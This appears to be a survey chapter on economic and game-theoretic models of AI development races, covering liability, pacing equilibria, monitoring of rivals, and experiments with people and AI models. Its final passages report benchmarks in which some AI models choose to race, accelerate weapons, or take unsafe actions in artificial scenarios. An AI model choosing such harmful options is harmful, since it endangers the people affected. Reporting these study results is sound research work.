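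Suppose a safe system earns its firm $100 million per period when it is the only one on the market, and an unsafe one costs its firm $500 million. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The two firms' systems use similar technology, so both are safe 72% of the time, rather than the 64% that independent risks would imply. Tests catch every unsafe system. Firms that release at the same time split the market, and each earns half the profit if its system is safe or pays half the liability if it is unsafe.

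A firm that releases early and alone loses $20 million on average in the first period (80% of $100 million minus 20% of $500 million), and it learns nothing that the tests wouldn't have shown. Together, the two firms would do best if both waited. Whether they do depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps. The table gives the expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

| Share the early firm keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Only one releases early | Equilibrium |
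|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 each | 34 each | 45.6 for the early firm, 22.4 for the other | Both release early |
| 70% | 44 each | 34 each | 38.4 for the early firm, 29.6 for the other | Either both release early or both wait |
| 60% | 44 each | 34 each | 31.2 for the early firm, 36.8 for the other | Both wait |

At 80% the two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 70% they are in a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in the stag hunt to the fear of missing out. At 60%, with the same systems and liability, both firms test before release.

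A race is more likely when the firms' systems are more alike. If the rival's system proves unsafe, a firm with a safe one faces no competition in the second period, whether or not it had a head start. So a head start helps only if both systems are safe, which happens more often when they share technology.

Similar technology can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the two systems are identical, the chance that they are unsafe is 25%, tests catch only 70% of unsafe systems, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market. Because the systems are identical, one firm's release shows the other whether its own system is safe. If both release early, each expects to earn $12.5 million, and if both wait, each expects about $5.6 million. But a firm that releases early alone expects to lose $5 million while the other gains $30 million by watching, so both wait. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient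 entry, because the firms would earn more together by releasing early. But when the harm to society is very large and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early.

A monopolist releases its product at the socially best time if its liability is L = D/(1 + C), where D is the harm and C is the benefit to consumers per dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm, it should pay for half of the harm, because it receives only half of the benefit. A monopolist that had to pay for all the harm would release a useful product too late.

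This rule doesn't stop two firms from racing. In the 80% case, both release early even though each would earn more if both waited. Liability would have to rise from $500 million to more than $616 million before each firm preferred to wait regardless of what the other did. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the advantage of being first, for example by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If that isn't enough, they think direct regulation may be justified.

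In this model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does any more harm, which would not be true of an AI that had escaped its developer's control. The firms also can't spend money to make systems safer, so the model explains when they release a system but not how much safety work they do.

### Advisers with different biases

Competition might also affect AI models' goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can sometimes get the benefit of a perfectly aligned model even when every provider has its own agenda. Their example is drug companies that offer AI advisers to doctors.

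Suppose half of a doctor's patients need company A's drug and half need company B's. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 6. Each company values the patient's health equally but gains another 5 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. If the doctor has only A's adviser, it always recommends A's drug, because even when a patient needs B's drug, A gets 11 (6 plus 5) from its own drug and 10 from B's. The doctor then gets 8 on average, and so does B, since it sells nothing.

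B can now offer an honest adviser. The doctor switches to it and gets 10. B gets 12.5, which is 10 for the patients' health plus an average of 2.5 from receiving 5 for half of them. A can't win the doctor back with a biased adviser, so honest advice is an equilibrium.

This works because the companies' biases cancel out. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, one company gains 5 and the other gains nothing, so their average score is always the patient's health plus 2.5. The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' scores for each outcome matches the user's own score, apart from a constant. In mathematical terms, the user's utility lies in the convex hull of the providers' utilities.

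The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user did worse in equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned model. Any provider could then win the user by offering such a model. In equilibrium no provider gains by changing its choice alone, so each must do at least as well under the current arrangement as it would by switching. The same must hold for the weighted average of the providers' scores. But that average equals the user's own score, which is lower under the current arrangement, so the supposition is false. If the average matches the user's score only to within an error ε, the user loses at most 2ε.

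Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is plausible. They reworded a prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect judges of 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination of judges had about 52% less squared error than the best single judge, and for film ratings the reduction was more than 70%. In small simulated markets, users did better as providers joined, and in most cases adding a second provider was enough to bring a significant gain. These experiments suggest that a varied group of models can meet the condition even when no single model is well aligned, but they don't show that real companies compete in this way.

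A bias that all providers share would not cancel out. If every drug company gains when the doctor prescribes a drug instead of exercise, the average keeps that bias and the guarantee does not apply. AI developers that use similar data and methods may well share errors too. The user must also be able to tell which adviser gives the best results, so the problem of observability remains. Collina and colleagues assume that the user judges and uses the models optimally, and they call their analysis highly stylized.

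Their first model has only one kind of user. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users who want different things. If providers can tailor a model to each user, competition still serves every user under a similar condition. If each provider must offer the same model to everyone, there can be equilibria in which users learn nothing useful from the models. A provider may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

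Such reticence could benefit public safety. The guarantee is that users get what they want, which does not protect a hospital whose computers a criminal user wants to attack. A market that served every customer perfectly would serve the criminal too, unless something outside the market gave providers a reason to refuse.

### Where the market models and the race models part

In Tsoy's travel agency example, an agency that makes an error loses customers to its rivals, so a safer agency wins business. Most of the race models instead assume a shared disaster, which harms every competitor no matter which one caused it. A careful firm then suffers along with the careless one and gains no customers from its caution. The market models also need failures to happen early and visibly enough for customers to react, whereas in Armstrong's race the only failure comes after somebody has won.

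The models differ most in what a developer gives up for safety. Tsoy's firms spend money on it, whereas a racing developer loses time. Suppose the $2 million tests from the start of this section also delay the release, and customers worth $3 million in profit go to a faster rival. The tests now cost the company $5 million and save it at most $4 million, so it skips them even if it bears the whole loss. The tests may still be worth running for society, because the $3 million has only moved from one company to another.

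Competition therefore gives a company reason both to be careful and to hurry, since customers may leave if its product fails or if it is late. The market models assume that failures lose a company more business than delays do, and the race models assume the reverse. Which assumption is more accurate for AI depends on what buyers notice and how long an early lead lasts.

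## What happens when one developer holds back

A developer that thinks the race is dangerous can slow down or leave, but many people in the industry believe this would make matters worse. Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* gives the usual reasoning inside AI labs, which is that if they don't build human-level AI, someone else will, and less responsibly. People who would like AI to slow down have the same worry. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that criticism will mostly discourage the most careful companies, so that reckless ones build it first.

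This replacement argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build the dangerous system whether or not this developer does.
2. If this developer holds back, a rival takes the lead.
3. The rival is less careful.
4. This developer's presence doesn't make the rest of the race more dangerous.

Suppose a careful developer would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it led the race, and a careless one would have a 10% chance. If the careful developer stays out, the careless one leads and the risk is 10%. If the careful developer enters and leads half the time, the risk is the average of 2% and 10%, which is 6%, so with these numbers it ought to enter.

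The fourth premise is easy to overlook. A new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and must itself hurry to keep up. Suppose the careful developer's entry raises the two figures to 5% and 15%. The average is then 10%, which cancels the whole gain, even though the careful developer is still three times as safe as its rival. If it leads less than half the time, the average rises above 10% and its entry does harm.

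| Risk of disaster (10% if the careful developer stays out) | It leads half the time | It leads a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurries (2% and 10%) | 6% | 8% |
| Everybody hurries (5% and 15%) | 10% | 12.5% |

The same calculation applies to a developer already in the race that is thinking of leaving. If staying means a 6% risk, it should leave only if its rival would then slow down enough to bring the rival's own risk below 6%. Nobody has measured how much one company's presence speeds up the others, so people who make the replacement argument are guessing at the number that matters most to it.

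### What the rival does next

If one developer holds back, a rival may not simply take the lead and carry on as before. Sharpe (2025) argued in the online forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI* that AGI is not inevitable, and a commenter called Larks suggested three reasons a pause by one country might not tighten the race. The other country might gain such a commanding lead that it had room to be careful. It might pause too, because it had less reason to hurry. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. All three could also happen between companies.

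In Armstrong's model, the strongest team's departure can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how close the remaining teams are. When capabilities are public and coming second is as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6. The strongest leads by 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If it drops out, the next team leads by 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. But if the weakest team had a capability of 1.1 instead of 0.6, the new leader would be ahead by only 0.1 and the risk would rise to 90%.

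Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in the comments on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI* that if the United States paused, its competitors would have no frontier research to copy and would need longer to reach the same insights themselves.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect for two countries. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. For both figures to hold, about 81% of the follower's progress at the start must come from the leader's discoveries. The follower slows down as the gap closes because it has less left to learn from the leader. The 81% follows from the scenario and was not measured. It also depends on the follower having weaker research of its own. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close the same gap in 4.4 months, and the leading AI companies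 are probably closer to this case.

Carl Shulman, one of Armstrong's co-authors, replied to Larks that copying does slow the follower somewhat, but that a pause by the leader still narrows the gap. He added that most of the slowing comes early, when it matters less. Gan finds a case where one-sided restraint backfires for a similar reason. If a country caps the monthly risk its own developers may take, they are less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the cap slows them mainly in the late stages. A foreign rival still racing can then catch up just when the systems are most dangerous, which raises the risk to the world.

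Theory doesn't settle whether rivals also slow down when one developer does. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer's credible commitment to caution slows its rivals, but in Gan's model of competing labs it can make them speed up.

A leader may have good reason to hold back even if its rival won't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing means taking full precautions, which slows a state down, but a state with a large enough lead may still win. If it fears a catastrophe enough, pausing is its best choice whatever the other state does. But the state that is behind may see the pause as its one chance to overtake. If it fears a catastrophe less, it races, so the race can continue even when the leader is right to pause.

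### Everyone is the careful one

The third premise depends on a developer's opinion of itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan observes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their part in the race on the grounds that they would handle the technology more safely than somebody else. They can't all be the most careful, and a developer's confidence in its own caution is weak evidence when its rivals have the same confidence in theirs.

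Tan calculates how much this belief adds to the reward for being first, and calls the amount the saviour premium. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability 98% and its rival's with probability 90%, and that it would lose 100 in a disaster. Being first then reduces its expected loss from 10 to 2, so the premium is 8, on top of any profit. If it would lose 1,000, the premium is 80. The people who are most afraid of AI can therefore have the strongest reason to race, as long as they trust themselves more than they trust others.

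If the belief is wrong, the replacement argument fails even when its other premises are true. Suppose the "careful" developer in the first example is in fact as dangerous as its rival. Its entry then leaves the risk at 10% if nobody hurries and raises it to 15% if everybody does.

### Do developers want to go slower at all?

The argument so far assumes that developers would like to slow down if the others did. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, disputed this in May 2025 in the comments on Sharpe's essay. Sharpe had written that everyone might privately think the race is madness while nobody wants to be the one who urges caution, and Barnett replied that there is no such trap.

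Barnett argued that an AI company can't impose extinction only on others, the way a factory can dump its waste on its neighbors, because its founders, staff and investors would die too. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also be widely shared, whichever company finished first. Each company's private calculation therefore already includes much of what society would want it to consider. Barnett took this picture from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single planner weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. On this view, companies move fast because they think the risk is lower, or the benefits greater, than their critics do, and an agreement between the companies wouldn't resolve that disagreement about facts and values.

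Shulman replied that a company considers only the risk it adds to the risk its competitors already create. If the others might destroy the world anyway, a little more danger seems acceptable in order to get ahead. The others then reason the same way, starting from a higher level of risk. The two developers in the release-date game raised the risk in this way, although an accident would have hurt them equally. Coming second can also be very expensive. A company whose models are a few months behind might have to sell access at a loss while its competitors earn margins of 50%.

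Barnett's argument has another gap. A company weighs risks and benefits as society would only if its share of the losses is about as large as its share of the gains. A company that earned 1% of the benefits of AGI would need to bear 1% of the harm from a catastrophe, but its few thousand employees would be a tiny fraction of the people who died. Those employees would also be risking their own lives, but a person might accept that risk for wealth or a place in history and still have no right to impose it on everyone else.

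Barnett accepted that competition makes companies take more risk, but he doubted that the effect is big enough to make the best pace for society much slower than the actual one. He also proposed testing this by looking at whether companies lobby for limits on the whole industry, as they would if they wanted everyone to slow down but couldn't do it alone. He knew of no such lobbying.

Later evidence counts against him. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such a pause would amount to a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that holds only if rivals make and keep the same promise. In September Amodei went further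 and proposed pacing for the whole industry. This is close to what Barnett's test required, though it doesn't show how much slower the companies would want to go, and Amodei's critics suspect other motives.

Katja Grace (2026) is less convinced that the obstacles are so large. In *An easy coordination problem*, she asks what exactly the difficulty is, when four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

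### When both firms would rather pace

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, on a scale from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).

A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits may strike at any time. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive, may increase as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

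Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose g = 0.5, α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, with time in years. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β, or 4% a year, but they soon rise above the threshold and risk disaster. If both pace, they move along the threshold at half speed, and their profits grow by 2% a year without that risk. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so it is worth more to the firms only if the hazard is below 2% a year.

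In general, joint pacing leaves each firm at least as well off as joint racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.02 here. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as the real race, where the hazard can change. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the two are equal.

Below this cutoff, pacing can't last. Either firm could start racing and stay at least level with its rival, whatever the rival did. It would face the same danger as in a joint race and earn at least as much, and even a joint race would earn it more than pacing.

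Above the cutoff, pacing can last, but racing may also be an equilibrium. If the firms are level and one is certain to race, the other would lose profit by slowing down without reducing the danger, because the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead. But a firm that is ahead can slow to the speed of the threshold and postpone the danger until its rival catches up. In the meantime it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, or 5% a year in the example. (β doesn't matter here because the rival races either way.) If the effective hazard is above 5%, the delay is worth more than the growth, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

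| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 2% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

The middle row is a version of Carlsmith's stag hunt. With a constant hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 8% a year, each firm is worth 16.7 times its current annual profit if both pace, and 14.3 times if both race. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

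Fudenberg and Koh work out a case, with different numbers, in which one firm slows down alone in this middle range. The leader is on the threshold and the follower is slightly behind. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold while the follower races to catch up. If the follower then slows down too, the danger never begins, but the leader permanently loses its lead. If the follower keeps racing, the leader's slowdown provides only a short period of safety, and the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Whether slowing down was a mistake for the leader depends on what the follower does after catching up.

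People who make the replacement argument assume that the follower will keep racing. In this model they are right if the hazard is low, but they may be wrong if it is higher, because the follower also fears losing its profits.

One reason this result offers only limited reassurance is that the firms fear a disaster only because it would end their profits. They would race at a hazard of 1% a year, even if the public found that chance of catastrophe intolerable. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of the loss to society.

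Restraint is easier to establish early. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader races forever, since by waiting it would give up a lot of growth and still be in danger for a long time. Faster safety research also helps, because a firm then gives up less by pacing. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 2% and 5% to 0.8% and 2%, and at a hazard of 3% constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

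Each firm also has to believe that the other wants to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models this problem with firms that can't start again once they stop, and whose rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, two firms that want to avoid disaster are very unlikely to race forever. A competitor that thinks the danger is imaginary can therefore do harm both by racing and by making the others doubt each other.

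### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In a model of two players racing to deploy AGI, the prospect of disaster does not deter them, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose it costs 4 to deploy AGI, and a safe system is worth 10 to the player that deploys first and nothing to the other. The system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't, there is a catastrophe and each player loses 50. The first player's expected payoff is 8 (80% of 10) minus 10 (20% of 50) minus 4, or −6. The other player gets no prize and has the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −10. Each player would therefore rather be first, although both expect to lose.

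If the damage from a catastrophe rises from 50 to 100, the payoffs fall to −16 and −20, but being first is still better by 4. The damage cancels out of the comparison, as it did for the three firms deciding whether to stay in the race to AGI. Tan calls the range of AGI values at which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". With damage of 50, it runs from 5, above which being first is better than being second, to 17.5, above which deployment is profitable in itself. With damage of 100, it runs from 5 to 30. A worse catastrophe makes more of the deployments irrational for the two players taken together, but it doesn't make either of them wait longer.

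This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms slow down when the hazard is high. The results differ mainly because Tan's players choose between being first and being second. They can't choose a world in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. Tan defends this setup by pointing out that the race is already under way, so a player should expect its opponent to keep going. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and can cooperate stably if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

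Much depends on this assumption. Suppose there is some chance that the rival will also hold back for good if this player does. Deploying first is worth −6 and being second is worth −10, so waiting is better if the chance is above 40%. If the loss from the catastrophe is 100, the payoffs are −16 and −20, and a chance of just over 20% is enough. A bigger disaster therefore makes restraint easier to justify, unless the player is sure that its rival will go ahead, in which case the size of the disaster cancels out.

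The same cancellation occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model when two firms are level and one is certain to race. Tan's result describes what happens once everyone has stopped expecting restraint, but it doesn't show that they were right to stop.

The models also differ in what the loser gets. In Tan's, the second player gets little or nothing, and one deployment ends the game. In Fudenberg and Koh's, both firms go on earning profits that grow as they advance together, so they have future profits to protect by pacing themselves. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 50, if the second player received about 42% of the value of AGI, neither would deploy before it was worthwhile for the two of them together. An equal split would remove any reason to be first. The other remedy is to make a player that deploys an unsafe system forfeit twice the cost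 of the catastrophe. Tan admits that no company or state could put up that much money against a global catastrophe, although a smaller sum would still help.

The disagreement might show up after a serious but limited AI accident. Tan predicts that such an accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was higher than they had thought could make pacing an equilibrium when it was not one before.

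### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a new system stays inside the firm for a fixed time before release. Until release, the rival can't see the system, and it brings no profit or danger. A firm that has agreed to pace can therefore race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival can never close.

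The more firms gain from pacing, the longer the delay under which they can sustain it. With the numbers used above and a hazard of 3%, the formula implies that pacing holds for delays of up to about 6.3 years. At 2.2% the limit is only about 1.1 years, and at 2% any delay is too long. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is. The limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the limits would be ten times shorter, or about 7.5 months and 6 weeks.

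The two results don't conflict, because the firms use the information for different purposes. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so they can learn only how close the race is, and a team that finds a rival just behind it cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm learns whether the other is keeping to the pace and can retaliate if it isn't. One way to sustain pacing is for each firm to pace until either firm breaks the pace, then race forever. The threat works only if firms detect a violation soon enough for retaliation to hurt.

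A measurement showing that a rival's unreleased model is nearly as good as a firm's own reassures the firm if the two have settled on a common pace, but alarms it if they are racing.

Better monitoring can at first make it harder for firms to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that expects to find out quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, then restore it when detection becomes fast enough. Tan expects problems late in the race, when evidence that a rival is about to deploy could push the other player into deploying an unsafe system first, whereas evidence that the rival is years away from AGI lets the leader take its time.

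The time available to respond to a secret restart can also shrink while both countries keep to a pause. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If the follower secretly restarted at the beginning, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it restarted two years later, it would need fewer than six, so inspections that were frequent enough at first would by then be too infrequent.

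Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an independent evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, a research organization that tests frontier models. An evaluator could also tell rivals only whether a developer has stayed within an agreed limit, not how close it is to that limit. Rivals could then keep a common pace while learning less of the information that makes a close race dangerous. This would not help developers that have no agreed limit, and Armstrong's warning still applies to them.

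## Experiments on competition and risk-taking

The models described so far calculate what a developer would gain from caution or speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether paid volunteers facing a rival behave as the models predict. Han helped build the evolutionary race models of 2020, so the experiment partly tests Han's own earlier work.

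None of the preregistered hypotheses was supported. People took no fewer risks when the maximum danger was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for gambling did not predict how they played. The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analysis that the researchers turned to after these null results, so they are better treated as ideas to test in the next experiment than as confirmed results.

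### Two companies and a prize

Each participant played a company racing an anonymous rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the players couldn't plan for the end. Under this rule, a race lasts nine rounds on average.

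The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned a small number of points each round. An Unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe move earned 1 point against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

At the end of the race, only a player who had won or tied risked losing all their earnings from it. A player who had played Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

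These rules make caution hard to keep up even when the maximum risk is 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and takes the whole prize, but has a 10% chance of losing everything. Its expected score is about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects only 6.8. At a maximum risk of 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61.2 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

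Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, made by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices | Risk to a winner who played Unsafe that often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
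| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

The preregistered comparison was between the last two rows. A typical winner in the 90% group had about an even chance of losing everything, but people in that group chose Unsafe as often as people in the 60% group.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't playing as their original model predicted. That group took more risks than either of the other groups, by a modest but statistically significant margin. So people do respond to danger to some extent, but they didn't respond to the difference the experiment was designed to test.

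To measure people's willingness to take risks, the researchers had them choose one of six gambles before the race. The safest paid 28 points for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 with equal probability. Those who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

### Following a rival

The clearest exploratory finding is that people tended to copy their rival's last move. Among players whose own last move was Safe and who were at about the average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe as if the rival had played Safe. That would raise a 50% chance of an Unsafe move to about 65%.

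The association is less certain than it looks. In the preregistered form of the analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the association as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. If both players in a pair started playing Unsafe early, their record would show one Unsafe move after another even if neither was reacting to the latest move.

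If the tendency is real, a Safe move would also make a Safe reply more likely. That would give some support to the hope that one company's restraint can slow the others down. Unlike companies, though, players in this experiment saw every move their rival made.

Position in the race also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker, even though the paper takes its title from it. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just played Unsafe, a lead didn't reduce risk-taking at all. In a simpler analysis that estimates a single effect of position for all players, those who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything. This is partly to be expected,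 because players get ahead by playing Unsafe.

Participants who played Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to play it later. The researchers call this early momentum, but the pattern could equally arise because some people were more willing to play Unsafe from the start.

All of the participants had a rival, so the experiment can't show the effect of competition itself. That would have required a group who developed the technology alone. Such a group might also have chosen Unsafe quite often, because Unsafe moves paid more in every round regardless of who won.

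The risk also fell only on the player who made an Unsafe move, whereas in Armstrong's race one team's carelessness can ruin everyone. Participants were therefore deciding about private safety, like a firm risking its own money on an untested product. It is hard to say whether the risk of a shared disaster would have made them more careful, because they would have had more reason to worry about the outcome but less control over it.

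Some experiments outside the AI literature do compare people with and without competition. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) pooled 45 experimental designs by different research teams, all meant to test whether competition makes people behave less morally. On average it did, but only slightly, and the size of the effect varied a good deal between designs. That variation is a reason not to rely heavily on any single game, including this one, since a different team with the same question might have designed a game that gave a different answer.

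### Role-playing the whole race

A game for two anonymous players leaves out almost everything a company's managers think about, but Intelligence Rising, a strategic role-playing game, includes much of it. Four or more teams play governments or technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google or Tencent, and lead them through an imagined race to advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) reviewed 43 of these games from the point of view of the people who ran them.

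No team in the 43 games delayed the final deployment of its most advanced system because of safety concerns, though some games included earlier pauses. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint is easier to establish early.

But the game's designers built the race into the rules, so the games can't show that AI development must become one. Intelligence Rising is meant partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and a game that never came close to catastrophe would do that badly. Players also know the session will end, whereas a real company expects to be in business the next day, and this may change how they behave. A team that declines to deploy gives up its last chance to see what happens, and nobody has to live with the result if things go wrong.

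The evidence consists of facilitators' observations, with no comparison group that played without a race. It can still be useful, as a war game can. If team after team fails to stop before the last step despite being free to do so, a company that plans to stop there should ask what would make its own position different. The games can't be used to estimate the probability that the company would fail to stop.

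### AI models in the same race

AI models can play a race game hundreds of times, which makes it easy to vary the conditions. Fernández Domingos and Han joined a larger group that had seven models play the two-player race from the human experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how the models and the human participants played over the first five rounds.

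| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how differently the players responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded strongly to a danger that people largely ignored. The evolutionary model predicts a similarly sharp change. At its standard settings, successful players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. These predictions are far from how people behaved. Fernández Domingos and Han bring the model closer to human behavior by assuming that people choose with much more random variation, but the model then explains less of what people do.

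GPT-5.4-nano has nearly the same average as people but plays differently. Its choices are hard to predict from anything in the race, including its rival's last move. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered about 87% of the players' records. All eleven occurred among the human participants. Claude Opus 5's records all fell into two of them, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's matched none. A company that used a model like Claude Opus 5 as a stand-in for its competitors would therefore see little of the variety found among people.

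The wording of the instructions strongly affected the models' choices. The researchers added a description of the company's executive, at one of six levels from very cautious to very daring. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let an AI agent make such decisions, a line in the agent's instructions could affect them more than anything the company's rivals did.

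Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. With GPT-5-nano, the share of Unsafe choices was 16%, 27% and 22%, and with GPT-5.4-nano it was 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither series shows the steady rise in danger that the race models predict as competitors are added. But this isn't a fair test of that prediction, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

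A model may also make legal moves without understanding the game. The researchers examined one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17% of cases. The researchers did not test the larger models this way. Those models may well do much better, but their choices alone are not enough to show it.

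*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that uses single decisions instead of a repeated race. It gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios, which an AI model wrote based on a public database of AI risks. Each scenario has the structure of a standard game. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits.

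Cobben and colleagues treat races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas, and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. They measured how often each AI model chose the action that was best for both sides together. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the rate averaged 47%, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the stag hunts, where a player loses nothing by being careful as long as the other side is too, the average was only 57%.

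Some models clearly responded to the difference between the two games. Gemini 3 Flash chose the jointly best action in 18% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of the stag hunts, as a self-interested player who trusted the other side would. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, choosing it in 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 31% of the stag hunts. It cooperated more often when the other side could gain by exploiting it than when cooperation would have been best for both. It may have predicted that the other side would not cooperate, which is enough to make cooperation fail in a stag hunt.

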